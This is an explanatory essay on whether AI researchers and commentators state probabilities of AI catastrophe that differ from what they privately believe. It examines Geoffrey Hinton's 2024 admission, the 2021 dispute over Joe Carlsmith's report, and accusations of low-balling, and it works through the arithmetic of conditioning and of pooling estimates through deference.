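# Do people say what they believe when they state a probability of AI catastrophe?

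## What would it mean to shade a probability of AI catastrophe?

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The "p" stands for probability, so a researcher with a p(doom) of 10% thinks there is about a one in ten chance of such a catastrophe. AI researchers share their figures with each other. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within days interviewers on the BBC and CNN were asking a Nobel laureate and a chief executive for their p(doom).

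A person's *credence* is the probability they privately assign to a claim, and their *stated figure* is the probability they give to an audience. Listeners normally assume that the two match. A speaker *shades* a figure by stating it above or below their credence because of the effect they expect it to have on the audience or on themselves. Shading upward is *inflation* and shading downward is *deflation*. A researcher with a credence of 40% who tells a minister 15%, so that he won't think she is a crank, is deflating. A campaigner with a credence of 5% who says 30% to draw a larger audience is inflating. Some speakers withhold their number, and they may also do this for effect.

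### The figures in circulation in late 2026

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news outlet Axios on 9 September, collects several of the best-known estimates. Two others from the same week are available in the speaker's own words. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies whether AI systems will keep to human intentions, wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express, which printed the post, adds that he was not speaking for the company and that he rates the risk from today's models as low. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, answered a question about the same outcome over the same decade.

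| Speaker | Stated figure | Outcome | By when | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | his post on X, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | within a decade | BBC *Newsnight*, 9 September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | "a catastrophic outcome" | no date | earlier statements, in Scribner |
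| Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models | around 20% | "p(doom)", with no definition | no date | earlier statements, in Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)", with no definition | no date | earlier statement, in Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)", with no definition | no date | his post on X, in Scribner |

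Only Hubinger's and Hinton's entries have both an outcome and a deadline, so readers have to guess what the others mean. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Musk's 20% and Hubinger's 10% may therefore be probabilities of different events. The only clue to Musk's meaning is second-hand. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that Hinton said in an earlier interview that he agreed with Musk on a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over".

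Some speakers not in the table put the risk at zero or decline to give a number. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gives a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) quotes Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as saying that the risk is "not zero" and that any number would be "just guessing".

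Hinton's figures show that the same number can be attached to different outcomes and deadlines. The *Fortune* report gives 10–20% for AI taking control, Basir gives 10–20% for human extinction within 30 years, and NDTV Profit gives 10–20% for "catastrophic harm", with no deadline. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* gives 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. Reporters introduced some of this variation. When Huang attacked Hinton's estimate on the podcaster Ezra Klein's show in October 2026, Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) described the estimate as a 10–20% chance of extinction in the coming decades, while Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) described it as a risk of 10% or more of "catastrophic consequences". A reader who compared the two articles might conclude that Hinton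 had changed his claim, though he had said nothing new in between.

### Four numbers from one sincere person

A person who never shades her probability of AI catastrophe can still truthfully give several different figures. Suppose four interviewers question a researcher in one week, and her opinions about AI are settled.

- What is the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years? She says 4%.
- What is the chance that it does so this century? 10%. This includes the 4%, plus the risk in the decades after.
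- What is the chance this century of either extinction or a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but never again decide their own future? 20%.
- What is the chance of that same outcome if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people across the board? 25%.

The last figure follows from the one before it. She thinks it 80% likely that somebody will build superintelligence this century, and she thinks that all the risk runs through it. Write C for the catastrophe and S for the building of superintelligence. Then

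P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not-S) × P(not-S)

0.20 = P(C given S) × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20

and P(C given S) is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. Four headlines could now give her p(doom) as anything from 4% to 25%, a sixfold spread, although her beliefs did not move all week.

Her answers must still be consistent with one another. Extinction within ten years is included in extinction this century, which is included in extinction or loss of control this century, so her first three figures must not fall as the question widens. If she had said 10% for the decade and 4% for the century, she would have contradicted herself. This is almost the only check a listener can make from the numbers alone, and the listener has to know which outcome and deadline each number refers to.

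Conditions can change a stated figure even more. On 12 September the CNN interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei what percentage he put on AI killing all humans. According to the fullest text of the reply, in the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei said that he "used to talk" in unconditional probabilities because it was an easy way to express himself, but that he now finds it more illuminating to separate the paths. He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. The invented researcher could also answer this way without giving up her 20%. If she thought careful and careless development equally likely, she might hold 5% for the careful path and 35% for the careless one, which average 20%. Amodei's new way of speaking is therefore compatible with his old range. But it is less informative, because nobody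 can work out an overall figure without knowing how likely he thinks each path is, and he did not say.

### Telling shading from its look-alikes

A stated probability can differ from what the speaker thinks, or from what the speaker said last year, even when the listener knows exactly which outcome, deadline and conditions the speaker means. Shading is one of several possible explanations.

Rounding is the most trivial way for a stated probability to differ from a believed one. A person with a credence of 17% says "about 20%" because people rarely say 17%, and she would say the same to any audience. If she rounds up for a rally and down for shareholders, she is shading her probability slightly.

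People also change their minds. Hinton told the BBC that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer, according to *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Someone who comes to expect the danger sooner ought to raise their ten-year figure, even if their figure for the century stays the same. The invented researcher's ten-year figure might rise from 4% to 8% while her figure for the century stayed at 10%, and an opponent with both recordings could present her honest revision as campaigning.

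Deference to colleagues is harder to see from outside. A person's *own-reasoning estimate* is the probability they reach from the arguments alone. Their *all-things-considered estimate* is the one they hold after giving weight to other people's opinions. For example, the researcher's own arguments might lead her to 35%, but she settles on 20% because she knows that several people she respects say 5%. Both figures are sincere, but they answer different questions. Hinton has drawn this distinction between two figures of his own. Only the all-things-considered estimate is a credence in the full sense, because it is the one she would act on. If she states one kind of estimate and her hearers take it for the other, they will misunderstand what she believes.

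Shading differs from all of these in the reason for the gap. A speaker has not shaded her figure if she would have given the same one, for the same claim, to a hearer on whom it could have no effect. Wanting the figure to have an effect is not enough to make it shaded. A doctor may tell a smoker the odds of lung cancer purely to make him stop, and still believe those odds. In an October 2026 *Guardian* interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton said that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", and compared it to hearing that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing. This remark states his purpose, but it would be an admission of shading only if he had added that the purpose changed the number.

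It is a borderline case of shading to give different audiences the answers to different questions. The researcher could tell investors 4% and a protest meeting 25%, without saying what either number refers to. Both would be her real estimates. But if the investors had asked about extinction or loss of control this century, to which her answer is 20%, she would have deflated her probability by answering a different question. If they had asked something as vague as "what's your p(doom)?", it would be more accurate to say that she chose a convenient reading of the question, though the investors would be misled in both cases.

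### Why nobody can catch a shaded figure afterwards

With most forecasts, a habit of shading eventually shows in the forecaster's record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. If it rains on thirty, the forecasts were too low, whether the cause was a bad method or a wish to please the tourist board.

Forecasts of extinction by AI have no such record, and there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency. Scribner says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Huang criticized Hinton's 10% on the same grounds, saying, according to Geo News, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. His reply is fair, and it means that Huang's 0% is no better supported than Hinton's 10%.

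Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle the matter either. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Hinton says in the *Guardian* interview that there is no second chance and no way to "rerun the game". If humanity survives, the result is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one speaker puts the risk of extinction in a given decade at 20% and another at 1%, and a listener thinks them equally likely to be right. The first speaker has given survival a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.99, so if the decade passes safely, the listener's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. The first speaker can also say, correctly, that they forecast an 80% chance of survival. Methods for scoring forecasters work well on elections but have almost no outcomes to score here. If the catastrophe were a loss of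 control that left survivors, someone could still check the forecasts.

A speaker's credence may also be a wide range rather than a single number. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he told the BBC it was "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, and in the *Fortune* interview the only common ground he would claim among experts was that the chance of a takeover is very likely above 1% and below 99%. Someone who finds anything between 5% and 30% plausible can pick the end that suits the audience without stating a number they disbelieve, and may not notice they are doing it. This is not evidence that any particular speaker shades, but it does mean that one who did would run little risk of exposure.

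### Three grades of evidence

Events will not show whether someone shaded their probability, so the evidence has to come from what people say about the figures. The strongest evidence is a speaker's own admission that they gave a number they didn't believe. Another person's report of what the speaker says in private is weaker, and an inference from inconsistent public statements is weaker still.

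Such an inference holds only if the statements concern the same outcome, deadline and conditions, and the speaker has not changed their mind in between. Few pairs of quotations meet these requirements. Hinton's 10% for extinction within a decade looks odd beside his older 10–20% for a takeover, because the outcome is far narrower and the number has barely changed. But Hinton now expects the danger sooner and calls all his figures gut feelings, so he could believe both. The 25% that Basir attributes to Amodei and the "10% chance" Amodei mentioned on CNN do not show that he has softened his message. The 25% was for "extreme negative impacts", whereas Cooper had asked about the death of all humans, and Amodei brought up 10% as an example of a way of speaking he has dropped.

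Coxon's resignation post, which NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reproduces, contains a report of the second kind. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to him in private. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to hear such talk. But he named nobody, described their choice of words rather than any percentages, and was publicly arguing for a slowdown at the time. His post is decent evidence that some insiders sound calmer in public than in private, but it doesn't show that any of them states a lower probability than they believe.

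An admission is better evidence because only the speaker can observe their own credence directly, and because people usually have something to lose by admitting that they misled others. But someone who announces "I have been saying 10%, but I really think it is 50%" is making another public statement, to another audience, and it may well alarm that audience more than a plain 50% would have. If true, the admission shows that the speaker's stated figure differed from their credence on some earlier occasion, but the new figure needs the same scrutiny as the old one.

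## Who has admitted giving a figure other than their own?

Geoffrey Hinton has made the clearest admission. On 27 June 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, posted a question-and-answer session with him on YouTube. About 38 minutes in, he said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He then gave 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

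The date is that of the upload, so the conversation may be somewhat older. METR works on the dangers of AI, and Hinton was probably talking to people who would not have thought less of him for giving a high number. A clip of the remark then spread on X, and some people who shared it kept only half of it. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a public list of quotations and links, includes the line about 50% but omits the 10% to 20%. Further down, it reproduces someone else's list of estimates, which gives Hinton's figure as 10%. A reader could take away either number without seeing the explanation that connects them.

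### His figures before and after the recording

Hinton had sounded just as pessimistic eight months earlier, at an academic talk on 27 October 2023. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said of AI systems, "My guess is that they will take over", and added that this was his best guess and he hoped he was wrong. If his best guess was that they would take over, he must have put the probability above one half. But he gave no percentage, and people might survive a takeover.

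A 50% figure also appeared two weeks before the METR upload, in the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). It is hard to reconcile with what he told METR. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton used "existential threat" to mean AI that becomes very intelligent and decides it doesn't need people, and he put people's misuse of AI in a separate category. If AI has to outsmart humanity before it can cause that kind of catastrophe, the catastrophe can't be more likely than the outsmarting. The two figures are consistent if the 50-50 had a deadline and the later figure had none, or if Hinton meant that the risk is above 50% *once such AI exists*. In the second case, his unconditional figure would be something like 0.50 × 0.55, or 27.5%, which is much closer to the 10% to 20% he gives in public.

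His public figure has hardly changed since. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. This was the same range he had given METR six months earlier, although the Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented it as more pessimistic than his previous forecast. In a 2025 interview with CBS, he agreed with Musk's 10% to 20% for a takeover and called the number "just a wild guess", as TechSpot reported.

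The interviewer Nicholas Thompson suggested Hinton's figure of 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years, asking him in July 2025 whether it summarized his public comments. "More or less, yes," Hinton answered, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Within a few lines, the two were describing this as a 20% chance that AI "devours all of us", and neither remarked that this outcome was much narrower. In August 2026 Hinton gave CNN 10% to 20% again, Scribner reports.

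Hinton endorsed 10% on *Newsnight* in September 2026, when Hubinger's figure was already in the news. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton confirmed the phrasing when the interviewer checked it, and said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

In several of these interviews, Hinton agreed with a number that had already come up: Musk's, Thompson's summary of Hinton's past remarks, or the 10% figure from that week. The press reports don't show him repeating "more than 50%" to a general audience.

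### How much deference would it take?

The METR remark can be read in two ways, and only the second would count as shading. Hinton may have reached an estimate above 50% by his own reasoning, then sincerely lowered it to 10% to 20% because he knew that well-informed people disagreed. Or he may have still believed the higher figure and stated a lower one because people would accept it more easily.

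Some arithmetic shows whether deference could produce a drop of this size. Suppose that his own-reasoning estimate was 55%, that his colleagues averaged 5%, and that he ended at 15%, the middle of his range. Let w be the weight he gives his own estimate, with the rest going to his colleagues. If he takes a plain weighted average, then

w × 55% + (1 − w) × 5% = 15%

w = (15 − 5) / (55 − 5) = 0.20

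He reaches 15% only by giving his own estimate one-fifth of the weight. He would do the same if he counted himself as one of five equally good judges and the other four averaged 5%, even though it sounds very humble for a Nobel laureate on his own subject.

Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 55% becomes 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, and 5% becomes 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. On a plain average, the difference between 5% and 0.05% hardly counts. In odds it is a factor of about a hundred, so a colleague who is very confident of safety pulls the result down much further. The natural logarithms of the odds for 55%, 5% and 15% are 0.201, −2.944 and −1.735, so

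w × 0.201 + (1 − w) × (−2.944) = −1.735

w = 1.209 / 3.145 ≈ 0.38

The same calculation for both ends of his range gives these weights:

| Figure he ends at | Weight on his own estimate, plain average | Weight on his own estimate, log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Using log-odds, he could give his own opinion as much weight as everyone else's combined and still arrive at 20%. None of these weights is absurd, so the size of the drop is no evidence that he wasn't sincerely deferring to others.

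The result depends on whom Hinton means by "everybody I know". The 5% in the example matches the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who were asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century. The mean answer was 14.4%. If Hinton had used the mean, a weighted average would reach 15% only if he gave his own view between 1% and 2% of the weight, nearly abandoning it.

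Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with his two best-known colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% in 2023, and LeCun put it below 0.01% in 2024. A plain average of 55%, 20% and 0.01% is 25%, but the log-odds average is 3% because it gives much more weight to LeCun's very low figure. Hinton's 10% to 20% lies between the two results. There's no sign that he calculated either average, and someone adjusting by feel could arrive at any figure between them.

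### Deference or trimming?

The wording of the remark favours deference, though not decisively. Hinton gave other people's opinions as his reason and did not mention how an audience would react. Right after, he said that "we certainly have a good chance of surviving it", which is more natural to say with 15% in mind than with 55%. But he also said, in the present tense, that he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50%, and someone who had fully deferred would no longer think so. The word "plausible" is ambiguous too, since it can mean "likely to be right" or "likely to be believed".

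Hinton gave broadcasters the low figure and specialists the high one, as we would expect if he were softening his estimate for the public. But he gave the specialists both figures together and explained how they were related. He had also told the Toronto audience that a takeover was his best guess, which someone anxious to sound moderate would have avoided saying.

A figure trimmed to avoid embarrassment should also rise once high numbers stop being embarrassing. By September 2026 news programmes were treating Hubinger's figure as a serious claim. Hinton could have said 50% that week with little harm to his reputation, but he endorsed 10%, which is some evidence that he wasn't trimming. It isn't conclusive, because the 10% was for extinction within a decade and he may have meant something broader in 2024. People who have given the same range for two years also have a reason to stick to it,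 since any change makes headlines.

His descriptions of the number fit deference less well. In 2024 he described the figure above 50% as his own view and 10% to 20% as what he reached after considering what others thought. In 2025 and 2026 he called 10% to 20% a wild guess and a gut feeling. If he were still deferring, he would probably mention the other people at least occasionally. His gut feeling may have fallen to the pooled figure, or he may leave out the explanation because it takes too long on television. His remark to the BBC that 1% would be "very foolish" is also an odd thing to say about colleagues whose opinions supposedly lowered his figure from above 50%, although he could think them foolish and still allow that they might be right.

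Hinton's private conduct would be better evidence, because he should plan his life around 15% if he has sincerely deferred and around 55% if he is trimming. The only report of this kind is in the list of quotations mentioned above, which attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell a remark from 2024 that Hinton was "tidying up his affairs" and believed "we maybe have 4 years left". If accurate, this suggests a darker outlook than 10% to 20%. But Hinton was 76 at the time and had ordinary reasons to put his affairs in order, and someone else's post of Russell's account of Hinton's beliefs is weak evidence.

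Hinton openly says that he holds back on one subject, AI consciousness, for the sake of his audience. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI consciousness* quotes him telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he believes AI systems are already conscious but doesn't talk about it much, "because that puts people off from the other safety messages". His worry was reasonable, since Kantrowitz reported in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (June 2026) that most people who responded to the interview disagreed with Hinton, though they took the idea better than an audience had in 2022.

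This remark can support either reading of the earlier one. It shows that Hinton is willing to keep quiet about a belief when he thinks stating it would lose him listeners, so he may have done the same with his 50%. But it also shows that he is willing to admit when this is his reason. In the METR session he gave a different reason, and he had no obvious motive to hide his real one from that audience.

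On balance, sincere deference is the better explanation of what he said in 2024, though the case for it would be stronger if he had ever repeated his explanation in a broadcast. Still, someone who hears a founder of the field say "10% to 20%" will probably assume that the figure reflects his own understanding of the technology. By his own account, that understanding led him to a figure above 50%, and he lowered it because of other people's views. Whether or not this counts as a lie, the listener doesn't get his independent judgement. This matters most to someone who consults several experts. If each has already moved towards the others, five answers of 15% may look like separate assessments when they largely repeat one average.

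### Admissions that involve no number

Other people have said that they adjusted their public message about AI, but they don't describe changing a probability. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he entered the field to defend open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run) because he feared that a few companies would otherwise become too powerful. In his public writing he talked more about innovation and the spread of the technology. He believed those arguments too, but he chose them to suit what he called the "locally optimal discursive environment". He agreed when the interviewer described this more simply as saying things that made sense to people.

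Ball also said that he would bet in financial markets on his expectations about AI, but that he wants considerably more confidence before he recommends policies that affect many people. That is a defensible standard for advice, since a bad bet hurts only the person who made it. Ball has not misreported a probability, but a reader who tried to infer his forecast from his policy recommendations would probably conclude that he expects less dramatic change than he does.

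Some people make a still weaker admission, that they wish they had spoken more freely. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published an essay calling for more courage in talking about the danger. A moderator of the web forum where it appeared recommended the essay and admitted having been "at times more cautious in communicating my object level views" (views about AI itself) than they now wished. The moderator added that other people's advice to be careful had contributed significantly.

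This is evidence of social pressure towards caution, but a cautious person may have stayed silent, used milder adjectives or left out the worst scenarios without stating a false number. The journalist Kelsey Piper was more specific about a different danger, Covid-19. Early in the pandemic, she wrote that she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. Her statement identifies two audiences and a difference in what she told them. The moderator's statement lacks this kind of detail.

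The remaining testimony is about other people, so it is not an admission, however well placed the witnesses are. Jacob Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, and Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, make a similar complaint about colleagues.

### Why the number of admissions says little

Nearly forty well-known people have publicly given a figure or range for p(doom). Hinton appears to be the only one who has said on the record that he thinks one number and tells people another, and he may be honestly deferring to other people's views. No campaigner seems to have admitted overstating their probability to alarm people, no executive to have admitted understating one to calm investors, and no sceptic to have admitted saying zero while privately believing 3%.

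The small number of admissions doesn't show that shading is rare, because it depends on both how many people shade and what share of them admit it. Among a hundred speakers, there would be one admission if fifty shaded and one in fifty of those admitted it, or if only two shaded and one of them admitted it.

Admissions are likely to be rare even if the practice is common. A shaded figure works only while the audience takes it at face value, so a speaker who still wants the effect has to keep quiet. Speakers who don't notice that they shade their figures can't admit to it. Chance also affects which admissions become widely known. Hinton's remark came more than half an hour into a recording for specialists, and it spread because METR published the session and somebody made a short clip of it.

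Speakers may overstate their probability as often as they understate it, even though none has admitted to overstating, because that admission would usually do them more harm. Someone who admits to understating can say they were being too polite, and people who share their fears will probably forgive them. A campaigner who admitted to overstating would confirm what opponents already say about the whole movement, and would lose the trust of supporters who had acted on the number. An AI executive who admitted to either would also have to explain it to investors and regulators.

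## Why might someone state a lower figure than they hold?

A person who privately thinks an AI catastrophe is likely can have several reasons to state a lower probability. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, listed some of them in the comments on his 2021 survey of AI risk researchers. He wrote that calling a strange new danger unlikely but worrying makes someone sound like a sober scientist, while calling it likely makes them sound like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot". A high figure might also start a panic, which could lead to bad regulation or encourage companies to race. A figure further from what the audience already assumes also takes more work to defend.

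The worry about panic had some basis. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" in September 2026, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Many of the figures that alarmed them were 10% or 20%, which cautious speakers had considered moderate.

Advocates also have a tactical reason to state a low figure, because it may be enough to justify the policy they want. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a modest safety programme costing 1 unit would remove a tenth of the risk. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the programme's expected benefit is p × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100p, so it is worth funding at any probability above 1%. An advocate who believes the probability is 30% can argue for the programme using 2% and win over officials who would dismiss 30%.

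But suppose a much stricter measure would remove half of the risk and cost 50 units. Its benefit is 500p, which exceeds the cost only if p is above 10%. At her real credence of 30%, the strict measure brings a net gain of 100 units, compared with 29 for the modest programme. At 2%, it brings a net loss of 40, so her opponents can use the figure she stated to argue against the policy she thinks best.

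### The charge of low-balling

Bensinger first made his accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In April 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith posted a report there, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he had written for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He broke the danger into six premises and multiplied their probabilities, which gave about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity.

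Two days later, in the thread under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Bensinger objected that this meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen. He also worried more generally that effective altruists had a "track record of low-balling probabilities of AI risk" in their public writing, citing a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a 2017 summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and a 2019 draft by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

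The 80,000 Hours summary put the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed, based on private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10%. If so, the summary's range was below most specialists' estimates, and the summary didn't mention this. However, Bensinger's claim was slightly different, because it had no deadline and covered any permanent and drastic loss of the future's value.

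80,000 Hours may also have sincerely disagreed with the specialists. Max Daniel, another commenter, pointed out that people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to go into AI safety, so an outsider could reasonably discount their average estimate. He added that the early recruits might also be better than others at spotting the danger. Bensinger accepted the correction but still wanted the organisation to say openly that it disagreed.

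Christiano's draft is the weakest example, since Bensinger complained about its phrasing, which he said had led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent AI takeover was relatively unlikely.

### What readers learn from "at least 10%"

A person can state a lower figure than they hold by giving only a lower bound. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky gave a probability of "at least 10%" that somebody would develop transformative AI within 20 years, with no upper bound or best guess. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He considered the 10% bound moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find at least 1%.

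Bensinger could see why someone would write this way. A lower bound is easier to defend, and it may be all that a proposed action needs. But readers don't find out what the writer really thinks, and they come away anchored to the lowest number in the range. (Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears.)

"At least 10%" is true whether the speaker's credence is 12% or 70%. Listeners will usually guess a figure near 10%, with some reason, because a person who believed 70% would normally say "more likely than not". So a lower bound misleads people most when the speaker's credence is far above it. If a speaker believes 40% and a newspaper shortens "at least 10%" to "10%", readers see a quarter of the speaker's actual figure, even though the speaker said nothing false.

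Karnofsky has a good defence. He explained how firmly he held each bound and said the view mattered to how highly Open Philanthropy would prioritise AI. A funder that would act on 10% doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is 20% or 50%. The expert survey he found most useful also implied a 10% chance of AI as capable as a typical human professional within the same 20 years, so his bound wasn't obviously overcautious. The 10% also wasn't a p(doom), because his essay was about how soon the technology might arrive and he left its risks for later.

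People who aren't known for timidity also state lower bounds. Hubinger's figure in September 2026 was "more than 10%". Bensinger said that *at least* 80% of safety researchers would give *more than* 10%. When a commenter asked for his own probability, he put it above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated fields are as hard to understand as those of 2020 and nothing has already upended the world order. He had no unconditional figure that felt as stable.

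### Carlsmith's answer and his later figure

Bensinger also offered a psychological explanation. He imagined an effective altruist who starts with a p(doom) of 25% or 70%, worries about looking like a crackpot, and looks for a way to justify a figure between 1% and 10%. He said he didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith.

If this person succeeds, she is no longer shading, because she now believes the low figure. Social pressure has changed her credence, and even an anonymous survey wouldn't detect the change. An argument with many steps makes this easier. Six steps with a probability of 61% each multiply to about 5%, while six steps at 68% multiply to about 10%. A lean towards moderation that is too small to notice at any one step can therefore halve the result, and an equally small lean the other way can double it.

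Carlsmith replied that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. When he assigned low and high values to the premises, the result ranged from 0.1% to 40%. He had consulted specialists, and what he learned from them didn't match Bensinger's description of their views. He agreed that someone deciding what to worry about should pay attention to the higher estimates, but he considered this separate from his best guess. He wrote that people could low-ball to avoid looking alarmist or high-ball to be on the safe side, and that he had tried to do neither.

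Bensinger said that a 5% probability of disaster is no less extreme than a 95% one. In reply, Christiano defended low starting figures on grounds of likelihood rather than reputation. He said that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them don't happen. The case for expecting this one rests on a particular argument, so the probability depends on how likely that argument is to be right.

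In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, at least double his figure from about a year earlier. We would expect an increase if the original had been too low, but it doesn't show that he had believed the higher figure all along. He described it as a change in his estimate, and the new number was inside the range he had given Bensinger in 2021. The revised figure is also another lower bound.

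Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed with Carlsmith that there was "at least a 5% chance" of catastrophe by 2070, then said the number was "much too low". People with very different estimates of the danger can both accept a statement that gives only a minimum.

### Is it lying to keep quiet?

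Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, made a harsher accusation, mainly about policy. They said that too many of the people they had talked to, including safety researchers, investors and politicians, reasoned in four steps:

1. It would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) stopped, but this is infeasible.
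2. So I will advocate something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I state an extreme belief or back an infeasible policy, people will take me less seriously on the feasible one.
4. So I will be tactical about what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour rejected the last clause, writing that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends. They also thought it a bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes the position look rarer than it is, which makes it harder for anyone who does speak up. They said that people had dismissed them as a minority voice for this reason. They proposed that leading organisations announce that all such progress should stop, and that otherwise "there's more than a 10% chance we will all die", so even their example of frankness gave only a lower bound.

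Most of Leahy and Alfour's evidence came from private conversations with people they didn't name. The main exception was Christiano, whom they accused of the "loudest silence" for not calling for a halt. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and often pointed out that slower development would be safer. His colleague Eric Neyman described a truck that had circled Parliament Square in London showing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. A director of the campaign group behind the truck also worked at Leahy and Alfour's company. Christiano had therefore stated a high probability in public, even if he had held back views on policy.

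Another commenter, whose own p(doom) was about 35%, disputed what the silent people believed, saying that many of them expected good regulation to bring the risk below 10% without a halt. If so, signing the proposed statement would have meant misreporting their views. A different commenter thought the definition of lying was too broad. He takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it, so people assume he doesn't take them, but he argued that nobody would call him a liar.

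Eli Tyre agreed with most of the essay but described the behavior more mildly. He thought that many people working on AI policy say things they believe and leave out others that would damage their credibility. For example, they argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but don't mention that they also fear an AI takeover. Tyre would call it a lie only if they were asked directly about a takeover and implied that the risk was lower than they believed. He guessed that many would do this, but said he had no specific evidence.

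A commenter offered the researcher Jason Matheny as a test case. At a Senate hearing, Senator Peters asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Matheny answered that he didn't know. Some readers thought he was being evasive and probably believed the danger was real. Another reader checked the recording and found that the senator had finished by asking how fast AI was progressing and when the harder problems might arrive. "I don't know" can be a sincere answer to those questions. The readers who suspected Matheny were guessing at his beliefs from his career, which isn't enough evidence to show that he understated them.

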